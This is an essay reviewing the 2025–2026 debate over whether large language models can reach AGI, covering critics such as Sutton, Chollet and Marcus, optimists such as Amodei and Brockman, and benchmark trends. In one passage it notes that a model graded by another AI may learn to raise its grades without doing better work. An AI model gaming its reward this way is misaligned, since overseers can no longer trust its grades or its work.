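LeCun has kept his conclusion but now puts more weight on unfamiliar problems. In May 2026, he said that current LLMs aren't intelligent because intelligence means solving new problems without prior training, as The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports. He repeated his criticism at a computer vision conference in September, according to etailment's *LLMs sind keine AGI* (2026), which ranks AI below goldfish by this standard. A goldfish may well handle the physical world better than an LLM, but that same month, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human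 player to work out unfamiliar games.

### Imitation and experience

In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argues that LLMs learn what a person would say in a given situation, whereas an intelligent agent needs to know what will happen if it acts. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that leads to reward, so an agent can test its beliefs against results. Sutton thinks an LLM can't do this because it has no goal in the world. If a user replies in an unexpected way, the model doesn't change, and he takes this to mean that it never made a real prediction.

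Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton on his podcast, suggested that imitation could be a starting point. A model trained on a lot of text gets some hard problems right, and rewards can then improve it, as they did for the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because one can calculate the consequences of mathematical assumptions, but has to learn the consequences of actions in the world from experience.

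Sutton added that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Patel pointed out that many people cite the essay as a reason to scale up LLMs. Sutton agreed that LLMs use massive computation, but he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

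This is his argument against extending LLMs by known methods, and it generalises from history. He admitted that there was no reason why starting with human knowledge "has to be bad", and could only speculate that researchers get locked into it. One of his favourite examples, the game-playing program AlphaZero, learned without human games because it could play against itself as many times as needed. Nobody can practise running a company that way, so starting with human knowledge may be more valuable there.

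Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton said that infants learn by trying things, and that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so people have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this, but called copying a small thing on top of trial and error. But copying matters a great deal if AGI means doing what people can do and squirrels can't.

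By June 2026, Sutton had narrowed his criticism. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he described discovery as generating variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. He said "ordinary" generative AI lacks the evaluation step, but he counted AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs, and Claude Code among systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery". These systems can use a proof checker or a failed test to find their mistakes. Since Claude Code runs on an LLM, this is a substantial concession, though he had already treated mathematics as a special case in 2025. His objection still applies to work that is harder to check.

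He is still critical of today's methods. When he and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab in July, he called deep learning "weak and inefficient" and said it needed fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. In a podcast about the company, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he put LLMs at roughly a quarter of intelligence. That is milder than his 2025 comment to Patel that LLMs were "starting in the wrong place". He doesn't rule out fast progress, though. Jin Yezi (金叶子, 2026), in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*, reports that he gave a 10% chance that people will understand intelligence in depth by 2030, and 50% by 2040.

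### Learning on the job

The continual-learning objection is that an LLM stops learning when its training ends. Its parameters don't change with use, and it keeps nothing from a conversation unless other software saves it. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. Sutton told Patel that in a system with continual learning, new information "just goes into the weights", meaning the parameters. He thinks AI needs this because the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. Employees become useful by learning about their own company and what its clients like, and training data can't include all of that.

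Developers can't simply train the model on each day's work, because training on something new can damage what a network learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Patel summarizes Sutton as arguing that scaling won't help and that continual learning will require a new architecture, which will make today's separate training phase unnecessary.

One reply is that the LLM doesn't have to do the learning itself. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a post on LessWrong, argues that continual learning can be a property of the whole system. For example, the system could save notes about a client and look them up later. Astra's results support this over short periods. It scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its hidden reasoning between requests, although its parameters didn't change. ARC Prize also found that these runs were about 3.7 times as fast.

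Notes can't replace every kind of learning, though. A person can write down what a client likes, but has to practice to learn the violin. A job also lasts much longer than a puzzle game, so the system would have to decide which notes from many months of work still matter.

Even Sutton, according to Sequoia Capital, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a variant of standard neural-network training that he helped develop. If continual backprop works for LLMs, continual learning could be added to them, as reinforcement learning was. If continual learning requires a different kind of network, Sutton will have been right that scaling and known extensions were not enough. The lack of continual learning is the critics' hardest objection to dismiss in late 2026, because the two sides largely agree on what LLMs can't do and dispute only whether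 engineers can work around it.

### Stored skills and new problems

Chollet argues that scaling gave models more skills but did little to help them handle anything new. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path to AGI*, he says the pursuit of ever larger models blurred the distinction between memorised skill and general intelligence. In 2024, he said OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026) revisits that remark in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in LLMs.

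He has since revised his views more openly than the other three. After o3's results on the first ARC test in December 2024, he said the model showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024) and that everyone would have to update their intuitions about what AI can do.

Chollet kept his narrower claim about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, a talk at a machine-learning conference, he said that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization" (Chollet, 2025). He attributed the progress to other methods. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) names the "refinement loop" as the defining theme of 2025. In this loop, a system writes a program to solve a puzzle, tests it and keeps improving it. The 2025 contest drew 1,455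 teams, and the best scored 24% on the second, harder set of ARC puzzles.

Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that in spring 2026, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's scores rose from 0.43% to 7.8% between two models released three months apart, and Astra followed in September. According to Pixel Magazine, Chollet then said that progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought his forecast for AGI forward.

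ARC Prize also no longer expects people to remain more efficient than machines. It now describes a more all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as people do once it understands the rules.

These results show that systems built on LLMs can do more than repeat stored skills. They don't refute Chollet's claim about pretraining, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of Astra's ability came from pretraining. But the sufficiency claim also covers other kinds of training and external memory. If those produced Astra's ability to adapt, Chollet's argument no longer gives much support to the premise that known methods will fail.

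### Generalization and symbols

Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks become unreliable when a task differs from what they were trained on. In the 2025 lecture that R&D World describes, his examples included models that couldn't label the parts of an elephant and models that drew five hands when asked for three. He believes the mind has different parts that work in different ways, whereas an LLM relies on predicting sequences for everything.

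Sutton suggested to Patel that the explanation may lie in gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters. It looks for a solution to the problems in the training data, but if several solutions fit, nothing in the procedure favours the one that will also work on new problems. Patel answered that coding agents increasingly choose designs that experienced developers like, even though many other designs would also run. Sutton thought networks that generalise well do so because researchers have kept adjusting them until they did. That may be true, but it gives little reason to think researchers will stop succeeding.

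Tests of ordinary abilities cannot easily settle this question because nobody knows everything a large model was trained on, so a correct answer may come from either generalization or memory. ARC Prize reduces the problem by keeping some of its games unpublished.

Some of Marcus's predictions have held up. He expected GPT-5 to be underwhelming, and its release drew a considerable backlash, according to R&D World. In a 2022 essay, he wrote that scaling was not a law of the universe and would not solve the core problems, and proposed combining deep learning with symbols. Companies have since stopped relying on scale alone. According to Infobae, he said in November 2026 that they had been surrounding their models with conventional software since late 2023 and didn't want to admit it, partly because a simple story attracts more money.

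The essay's title, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", looks wrong in hindsight, because reasoning models improved greatly after 2022 and reinforcement learning on a neural network is still deep learning. It is also unclear how much the conventional software contributes. Infobae cites an estimate that 98.4% of Claude Code's program is infrastructure around a simple loop, but this measures the amount of code, not its importance. The infrastructure manages permissions, tools and memory, while the model supplies the knowledge of the subject.

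On the day Astra was released, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model seemed to be a genuine advance. He found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra built symbolic world models, an approach he had promoted for nearly a decade. But Astra wrote its notation as text, and ARC Prize describes no separate symbolic component that produced it. If training alone taught the network to do this, Marcus was right that symbols are useful, but developers may not need to build them in. He acknowledged that outsiders don't know how the system works, and called its robustness the key question.

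Sutton has publicly praised Marcus for being the first to make the case against LLMs, but they propose nearly opposite alternatives. Marcus wants to add symbolic parts, while Sutton thinks that is probably a mistake and wants agents to discover everything for themselves. Evidence of a weakness in LLMs therefore doesn't show that either alternative would work better.

At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about ten tasks for AI. When Astra came out, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of them. Three days later, he estimated that Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI*.

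Marcus also predicted that Astra would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and do best where answers can be checked. When Epoch AI tested Astra on its own staff's work, the model fell well short of the employee standard, which supports his prediction so far. But the tests were small, and Claude Fable 5.2 soon came considerably closer to that standard, so what he expected of Astra may not be true of language models for much longer.

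## The argument that language models can get there

The affirmative case starts from what language models have already done and reasons forward:

1. Models have become steadily more capable as developers used more computing power and better training.
2. Along the way, they have gained abilities that critics had called out of reach.
3. The remaining gaps are of the same kind as those that have closed, so known methods will close them too.
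4. AI now speeds up AI research, which will deal with whatever is left.

The record since 2020 supports the claims about the past. But a machine can improve for years and then reach a problem its method can't solve, so the claim that language models are sufficient for AGI depends mainly on whether the remaining gaps are the same kind as those already closed.

### What Amodei and Brockman claim

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have argued at length that large language models can become AGI, and both lead companies that would profit if that were true.

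In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei writes about "powerful AI" instead of AGI. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He thought it might be only one or two years away. The next month he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, that he was 90% confident of reaching it within ten years and gave roughly even odds of reaching it in one to three. He also said current models weren't "basically at AGI".

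Amodei's reasoning goes back to "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017. It argues that clever new techniques matter little compared with a few basic factors: computing power, plenty of good and varied data, long training, numerical stability, and an objective that keeps working at larger scale. Predicting text is one such objective, and earning rewards is another. Amodei therefore sees the reasoning models as a continuation of the same idea. He said that on a wide variety of tasks, Anthropic gets the same regular gains from reinforcement learning that it got from pretraining.

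Amodei's 90% is for powerful AI, which he says will probably resemble today's LLMs but could have a different architecture, involve several interacting models or be trained in a new way. It is therefore not the probability that LLMs are sufficient. He was much less definite when Patel asked about continual learning, saying that existing methods "may just be enough" and that he didn't know for sure.

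Brockman was more emphatic in April. He told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far text models can go: "it is going to go to AGI." OpenAI had just dropped its video generator, Sora, to concentrate on the GPT models. Brockman said Sora belongs to a different branch of the technology, which OpenAI is still researching for robotics. The "text models" he described also handle speech and images, and he stressed the software around them. When asked whether OpenAI might miss something by betting so heavily on one branch, he answered "absolutely, yes".

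Brockman also said he was "70-80% there" on AGI. He was estimating how much of the distance OpenAI had covered, not the probability of reaching AGI. He gave no unit for that distance, so the rest could take months or decades, and he admitted that deciding where to draw the line was more of a vibe than a science.

By September, Brockman cared less about the method. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called it a detail whether memory sits in the parameters or whether the system is a transformer. That makes sense for someone who wants to build AGI by any means, but it leaves very few designs that could prove his April prediction wrong.

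### What the trend shows

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fitted straight lines to the scores of models that had set records. Among models without reasoning training, the record rose 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Among reasoning models, which began with o1 in September 2024, it has risen 14 points a year.

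| Model | Released | Score | Trend line at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 165.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 |

The last two scores come from *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026. Epoch fitted the line before either model came out, so these scores test its predictions. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of the 90% prediction range, reaching its score about five months earlier than the line predicted.

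Gary Marcus has argued that scaling is only an observed pattern, like Moore's law about computer chips, and that "Moore's Law ran out". R&D World reports that his examples were Meta's Llama 4, which he said "fell off the curve", and GPT-5, which he called "just okay". He was right about Llama 4, whose Maverick version scored 133 in April 2025, days after a Google model had set a record of almost 145. But GPT-5 was almost exactly on the trend line, and may have disappointed people because they expected a leap. The best models have kept improving since.

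The change in slope is more awkward for Amodei, who describes a "smooth, unyielding increase" in capability. Progress became more than twice as fast when developers added a new kind of training. Lockwood, commenting on the essay, objects that people are reinterpreting scaling laws so that they still hold, as they did with Moore's law. This is fair, since the 2020 law was about errors in predicting text and Amodei now applies the term to almost every measurable skill. The objection doesn't weaken the sufficiency claim, which allows any known method. But if the line has stayed straight because researchers keep finding new methods, extending it into the future assumes that they will find more.

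Even a reliable trend doesn't show when models will cross a particular threshold. Epoch AI calculates the index by assuming that model m's score on benchmark b follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The formula explains why benchmarks seem to fall suddenly. GPT-4 scored 92% on a set of school word problems and 1% on a harder set in the style of a mathematics competition. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 91% on the harder set.

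On a hypothetical test of AGI with a difficulty of 180 and an α of 0.2, a model at 168 would score 8%. At the current rate of 14 points a year, a model one year later would be at 182 and score 60%. AGI could therefore arrive abruptly even if progress is steady, which supports the optimists' argument. But nobody knows the difficulty of AGI. Epoch can estimate a benchmark's difficulty only if some models get some of it right. If every model scores zero, the difficulty could be 190 or 400. Some abilities, such as learning a job over a year, may not lie on this scale.

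METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person, which is easier to interpret. Amodei cites its finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of about four hours with 50% reliability. Faster, Please!'s *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* (June 2026) notes that the latest models could finish tasks that would take an engineer more than a working day, compared with less than an hour at the start of 2025. That is at least three doublings in about a year and a half. At the same pace, models would reach month-long tasks around the middle of 2028. Completing a month-long task is closer to what people mean by AGI than scoring 182 is, though few employers would accept a 50% failure rate.

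### What the 2026 proofs refute

Two results from late 2026 are hard to reconcile with critics' earlier claim that language models retrieve and recombine what people have written.

In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The theorem means that, for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. The startup's research system, running an Anthropic model that isn't public, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). Scott Aaronson, for whom the conjecture is partly named, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that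 human experts have gone through and understood it.

On December 2, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of class groups, which are objects in number theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026) describes a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them, and a computer checked the main theorems.

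People contributed more than the word "autonomous" might suggest. They posed both problems and built the systems, and a specialist steered the work on class groups. Even so, the systems had no published proof to retrieve, and fluent writing can't get an invalid proof past a proof checker. These results refute the claim that LLM-based systems can't do original reasoning, but they don't show that a bare text predictor could have done the same work. Mathematics was also a major reason Patel, who had pressed Amodei with doubts in February, changed his mind by November.

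The proofs don't settle whether language models are enough to reach AGI under demanding definitions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says AGI must have every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of the best scientists and artists. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he considers coming up with an important new conjecture "much harder" than proving an existing one. Both proofs answered questions that people had asked. They also involved no physical skill or long period of learning on a job, and proving theorems is a tiny part of the paid work that OpenAI's charter uses to define AGI.

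### Work that a program can't check

Mathematics suits language models partly because a program can check the answers. Amodei's main doubt is whether success there will carry over to tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR gene editing, or writing a novel. He told Patel that this was his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" and that he was almost certain about software.

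Patel thought this emphasis suggested a lack of faith in the models, because people learn both kinds of work. Amodei replied that models were already applying much of what they learned from one kind to the other. If he turned out to be wrong, he expected the reason to be that they carried over a lot but not everything.

Amodei based his optimism on what happened with pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had taught it. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, it could continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough statistical regression. He thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change, starting with competition mathematics and moving on to code and then many other tasks.

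Patel objected, in the spirit of Richard Sutton, that companies now build special practice environments to teach models to use programs like Slack, which a system that learned as people do wouldn't need. Amodei answered that the aim is to provide enough variety for the model to generalise, not to teach every skill separately. This is plausible, but if he is right, the need for these environments should fall over time. If in a few years developers still have to build one for each new program, Patel's objection will look much stronger.

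Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI became very good at training models on tasks it could measure, and then widened the range of what it could measure. An AI can now grade another model's work against a list of criteria, although Brockman admitted that poems are much harder to grade. This kind of grading has a problem long known from reward models, which is that a model may learn to get higher grades without doing better work. Epoch's tests in November also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, a bias that would make their grades less reliable.

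The same tests are some of the best evidence on how much carries over. Astra was nearly perfect on FrontierMath's hardest problems but fell well short of the employee standard on Epoch's own work. In the research tasks, the six models Epoch tested tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the key findings. So the carry-over is clearly incomplete. There is still some, since Fable 5.2 met most of the requirements, and a simple program couldn't have marked most of that work.

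Ethan Mollick, a business professor outside the AI companies, tried similar work with Fable 5.2, and some of the tasks led him to call it "almost" AGI. Zvi Mowshowitz mentions that Mollick also had it reconstruct a famously hard humanities course and do original academic research. These trials are one person's impressions, but Mollick chose tasks with no answer key, and that is the kind of task on which the optimists most need evidence.

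### Do the failures shrink or move?

Models have been failing less often on tests that stay the same. Amodei recalled that models scored about 15% on OSWorld, a test of computer use, when Anthropic first released that feature, and 65–70% a year and a quarter later. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July. It reached 41.3% in November.

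Models also keep failing new tests because researchers replace those that have become too easy. Epoch AI finds that models usually reach a benchmark's ceiling within one to three years. OSWorld now has a harder version, on which OpenAI says Astra scored 72.6% while taking about 40 minutes per task. Astra's predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Designers of a new test look for things that models can't do, so they will find some whether or not a permanent limit exists. For the same reason, a high score on an old test doesn't rule out missing abilities.

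Critics have long considered physical work their strongest example of what language models can't do. According to Anthropic's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Fable 5.2 could control robots on tasks it had never been specifically trained for. On a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most AI systems designed for robots. These results don't show that it could repair a boiler in an unfamiliar house, but they are evidence against the idea that a language model can't do physical work at all.

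The claim that the remaining gaps are like the old ones is harder to defend for continual learning. Amodei first replied that models may not need much of it, because they start out knowing far more than any employee and can learn from whatever they read during a task. A million tokens is days or weeks of reading for a person. He also said that engineers using Claude rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company.

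Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of what a newcomer needs to know. His video editors, he said, have to spend months learning his taste and his audience's. He rated language models at perhaps seven out of ten for picking clips from a transcript, and said he could not coach them as he would a person. Amodei replied that a sufficiently capable model could study old interviews, viewers' comments and the edit history, and ask questions. He guessed that in one to three years a model would match an editor with six months' experience.

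To get there, Amodei suggested letting models read much more text at once, which he called an engineering problem. Patel replied that the limit had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had stayed in roughly the same range since. He added that users find models get worse as they approach it. Brockman favours shorter contexts combined with written notes. He told Stratechery that people used to think AI needed extremely long contexts, but that this combination had gone "unreasonably far". Both approaches extend known methods, so either would support the sufficiency claim if it worked over months. Neither man has shown that yet, though Amodei said there was a good chance of solving continual learning itself within a year or two.

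He also conceded that there is a "genuine puzzle" about how inefficiently models learn. They train on trillions of tokens, far more than any person hears or reads. He suggested that training partly plays the role that evolution played for people, whose brains don't start as blank slates. If so, developers need to do most of this training only once, and the inefficiency may not matter much for what the finished model can do.

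How much a persistent weakness matters depends on how AGI is defined. Amodei writes in a footnote that models are advancing fairly evenly in every direction, so uneven abilities may not matter in the end. That is reasonable if AGI means outperforming people at most valuable work, but if it means matching them at everything, one persistent weakness is enough to keep a model short of AGI.

### AI that works on AI

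The last part of the argument is that AI will help close any remaining gaps. In February, Amodei estimated that coding models were making Anthropic's work 15–20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. In his January essay, he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself.

The evidence has grown since then. In June, Faster, Please! cited Anthropic's figure that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. It also described an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who now works at Anthropic, in which an AI agent cut a small language model's training time by 18% without his help. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reported that Anthropic's researchers were automating much of their own work. When Astra came out in September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it the automated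 research intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space.

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress. Amodei himself mentioned Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose that writing code takes a fifth of a research team's time and becomes eight times faster. The team as a whole would work only 21% faster, and even instant coding would make it only 25% faster. If AI made nine-tenths of the work eight times faster, the team would work almost five times as fast. The speedup therefore depends on whether AI can take over the rest of the job, such as choosing experiments and judging results. Epoch found models weakest at those skills. Brockman compared the automated researcher OpenAI was building to a junior employee, who will probably pursue something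 useless if left alone too long.

Patel had two other reasons for doubt. In a 2025 study, experienced programmers felt more productive with AI, but by his account they got about 20% less done. He also argued that if good coding models speed up research so much, the company with the best one should pull steadily ahead, but the leading laboratories keep overtaking each other. Amodei replied that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself about productivity, and that a 5% effect had been too small to give any company a lead. The study tested older tools, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But the programmers in the study were confident too, so Amodei's confidence about his own company can't replace a controlled test.

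Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human help, according to an Economist article that Faster, Please! cites. If that happens, AGI could follow quickly. But if the successor weren't a language model, AGI would come from a different kind of system, and Amodei's forecast about powerful AI could come true even though the critics had been right about LLMs.

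## Experts who answer "not without something more"

Many researchers accept the optimists' evidence of progress but still think something is missing. They make the component claim, which is that LLMs will be part of an AGI once someone adds one or more new ideas. How optimistic this claim is depends on what the ideas are, how likely they are to be found, and how soon. People who make the claim seldom specify all three.

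### The missing pieces

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and ran it until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Exame, *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos*, 2026). At Davos in January, he said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" to reach AGI. Kahn reports that Hassabis listed four gaps: learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and reasoning and planning. He presumably expects one idea to close several of them.

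Kahn introduces Hassabis and LeCun as experts who hold that LLMs "are not a path to human-level intelligence". That describes LeCun well. Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade, though Kahn paraphrases him as saying it won't come from models built exactly like today's. The description fits him less well, because a model built slightly differently would meet that condition.

His estimate has since moved closer. In December 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years off, and by May he was suggesting about 2030, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In October he told the Wall Street Journal that he expected it in two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer", according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. The midpoint of his range therefore moved from mid-2033 to spring 2029 in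 ten months, though outlets disagree about some of his estimates in between.

His list of gaps changed much less. In April he named continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency, nearly the same list as in January. He now expects the missing pieces sooner, but he hasn't said that anyone has found one. Tom's Guide attributes his confidence partly to progress with agents. It also reports that he admitted choosing some of his more urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention. That is a reason to discount phrases like "the foothills of the singularity", which he used in May, more than his dates.

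Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the Gemini programme, was more restrained that month. The Decoder reports that he considers today's models strong at code and mathematics and increasingly general in their reasoning. He probably would have called them AGI if he had seen them in 2019, when GPT-2 was new, but he now thinks they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Few researchers admit so openly that their own standard has risen.

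Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In his November 2025 interview with Patel, titled "We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research", he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing". A chapter headed "SSI's model will learn from deployment" suggests that his company also sees learning on the job as part of the solution.

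Andrej Karpathy, another early member of OpenAI, gave Patel an interview in October 2025 titled "AGI is still a decade away". Karpathy also called the remaining problems "tractable", so his view is less discouraging than the word "still" suggests. Amodei's 90% forecast for powerful AI also covers ten years, so the two may differ mainly in how much of that decade they expect to need.

Francesca Rossi of IBM, a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is closer to the sceptics. She told Brodsky, in *Beyond big models*, that a model has to "truly understand, not just predict" to get close to AGI. She would combine neural networks with structured reasoning, for example by having a symbolic program check whether a language model's answer makes logical sense. Agents that write proofs in Lean now do roughly this, so part of what she asked for in 2025 already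 exists, though mainly in mathematics.

| Expert | AGI means | The "LLM" in question | What is missing | Odds of finding it | AGI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, 2026 | Every human cognitive ability | Models built like today's | Continual learning, memory, consistent reasoning | – | 2028–2029 |
| Vinyals, May 2026 | More than he would have asked for in 2019 | Today's models | Learning from experience, making real breakthroughs | – | – |
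| Sutskever, November 2025 | – | "These models" | Generalising as well as people do | – | – |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | – | – | Several "tractable" but "difficult" problems | Good, if "tractable" means solvable | About 2035 |
| Rossi, 2025 | Different things to different people | Neural networks that predict from patterns | Explicit reasoning, a grasp of concepts | – | – |

A dash marks an item that the statement leaves open, although the speaker may well have a view on it. The odds column has the most dashes. Hassabis's 50% estimate in January was for AGI itself, so it combined the chance of finding the ideas with the chance that they would be enough.

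### How far away is "one or two breakthroughs"?

Hassabis and Amodei give similar timelines, even though Hassabis expects to need new ideas and Amodei thinks existing methods may be enough. Amodei gave roughly even odds of powerful AI in one to three years, and Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three. Amodei also sees a good chance of solving continual learning, which is on Hassabis's list, within a year or two. If a large laboratory can produce a breakthrough every couple of years, needing one or two of them is hardly an objection to the optimists' view.

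LeCun could use the same words. He wants a world model trained on video and a planner that uses it, which might also count as two breakthroughs. But he would build a different machine around them and doesn't expect the LLM to do most of the thinking. We therefore learn very little from the number of missing ideas unless we also know the odds of finding them and what would be left of the language model.

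Suppose a researcher thinks that LLMs will become AGI if, and only if, somebody finds two things: a way for them to learn on the job, and a way for them to generalise as well as people do. She gives the first a 70% chance of turning up within ten years and the second 60%. If the two are independent, the chance of both is

0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42

or 42%. The other outcomes are that only the first turns up (28%), only the second (18%), or neither (12%).

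A journalist asks her whether LLMs will become AGI in the next ten years. She can say that it's possible, since she puts the chance at 42%. She can say that it's likely if someone solves learning on the job, because the chance would then be 60%. Or she can say "probably not", because there is a 58% chance that at least one piece will still be missing. All three answers are true, but each would make a headline that puts her in a different camp. She could also predict at least one breakthrough with some confidence, since the chance of that is 88%.

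Independence is a strong assumption here. If one discovery might provide both ideas, or the same progress might make both easier to find, the chance of getting both could be as high as 60%. If success at one tended to draw people and money away from the other, the chance could be as low as 30%.

The list may also be too short. Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil discussed the remaining hurdles on a podcast while both worked at Epoch AI. Barnett thought there might be only one or two major ones left. Erdil suspected there were more that nobody could see yet, because solving one problem in AI often uncovers another. If the researcher has overlooked a third idea with an even chance of being found, her 42% falls to 21%.

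### Why Patel changed his mind

Dwarkesh Patel interviews many AI researchers, though he isn't one himself, and he published his reasons before and after he changed his mind.

Patel (2025) argued in June that the lack of continual learning would keep LLMs from doing most office work. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to do jobs for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts, and rated their work five out of ten. He compared coaching them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one.

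Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 one would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. If all progress stopped in 2025, he expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear.

In a reply to the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, gave even odds that AI would be capable of continual learning by the end of 2028. He reasoned that AI would first become superhuman at programming and then speed up the search for the other abilities it lacked. In another reply, Ryan Greenblatt said he thought reinforcement learning already resembled the way people learn at work. Models were worse than people at judging their own results and learned less from each attempt, but he saw both as differences of degree that were shrinking.

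Patel knew Kokotajlo's kind of argument well. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he mentioned the idea that companies would build a superhuman AI researcher and let a million copies of "automated Ilya", named after Sutskever, work out the rest. He still wrote that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, as quoted by a commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. In February 2026 he pressed Amodei on the same point, and Zvi Mowshowitz called him "remarkably obsessed" with it in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

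On November 13, 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

He still believed that something was missing, but he had become much more confident that AI would soon find it. He did not say that models had learned to learn, and eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor".

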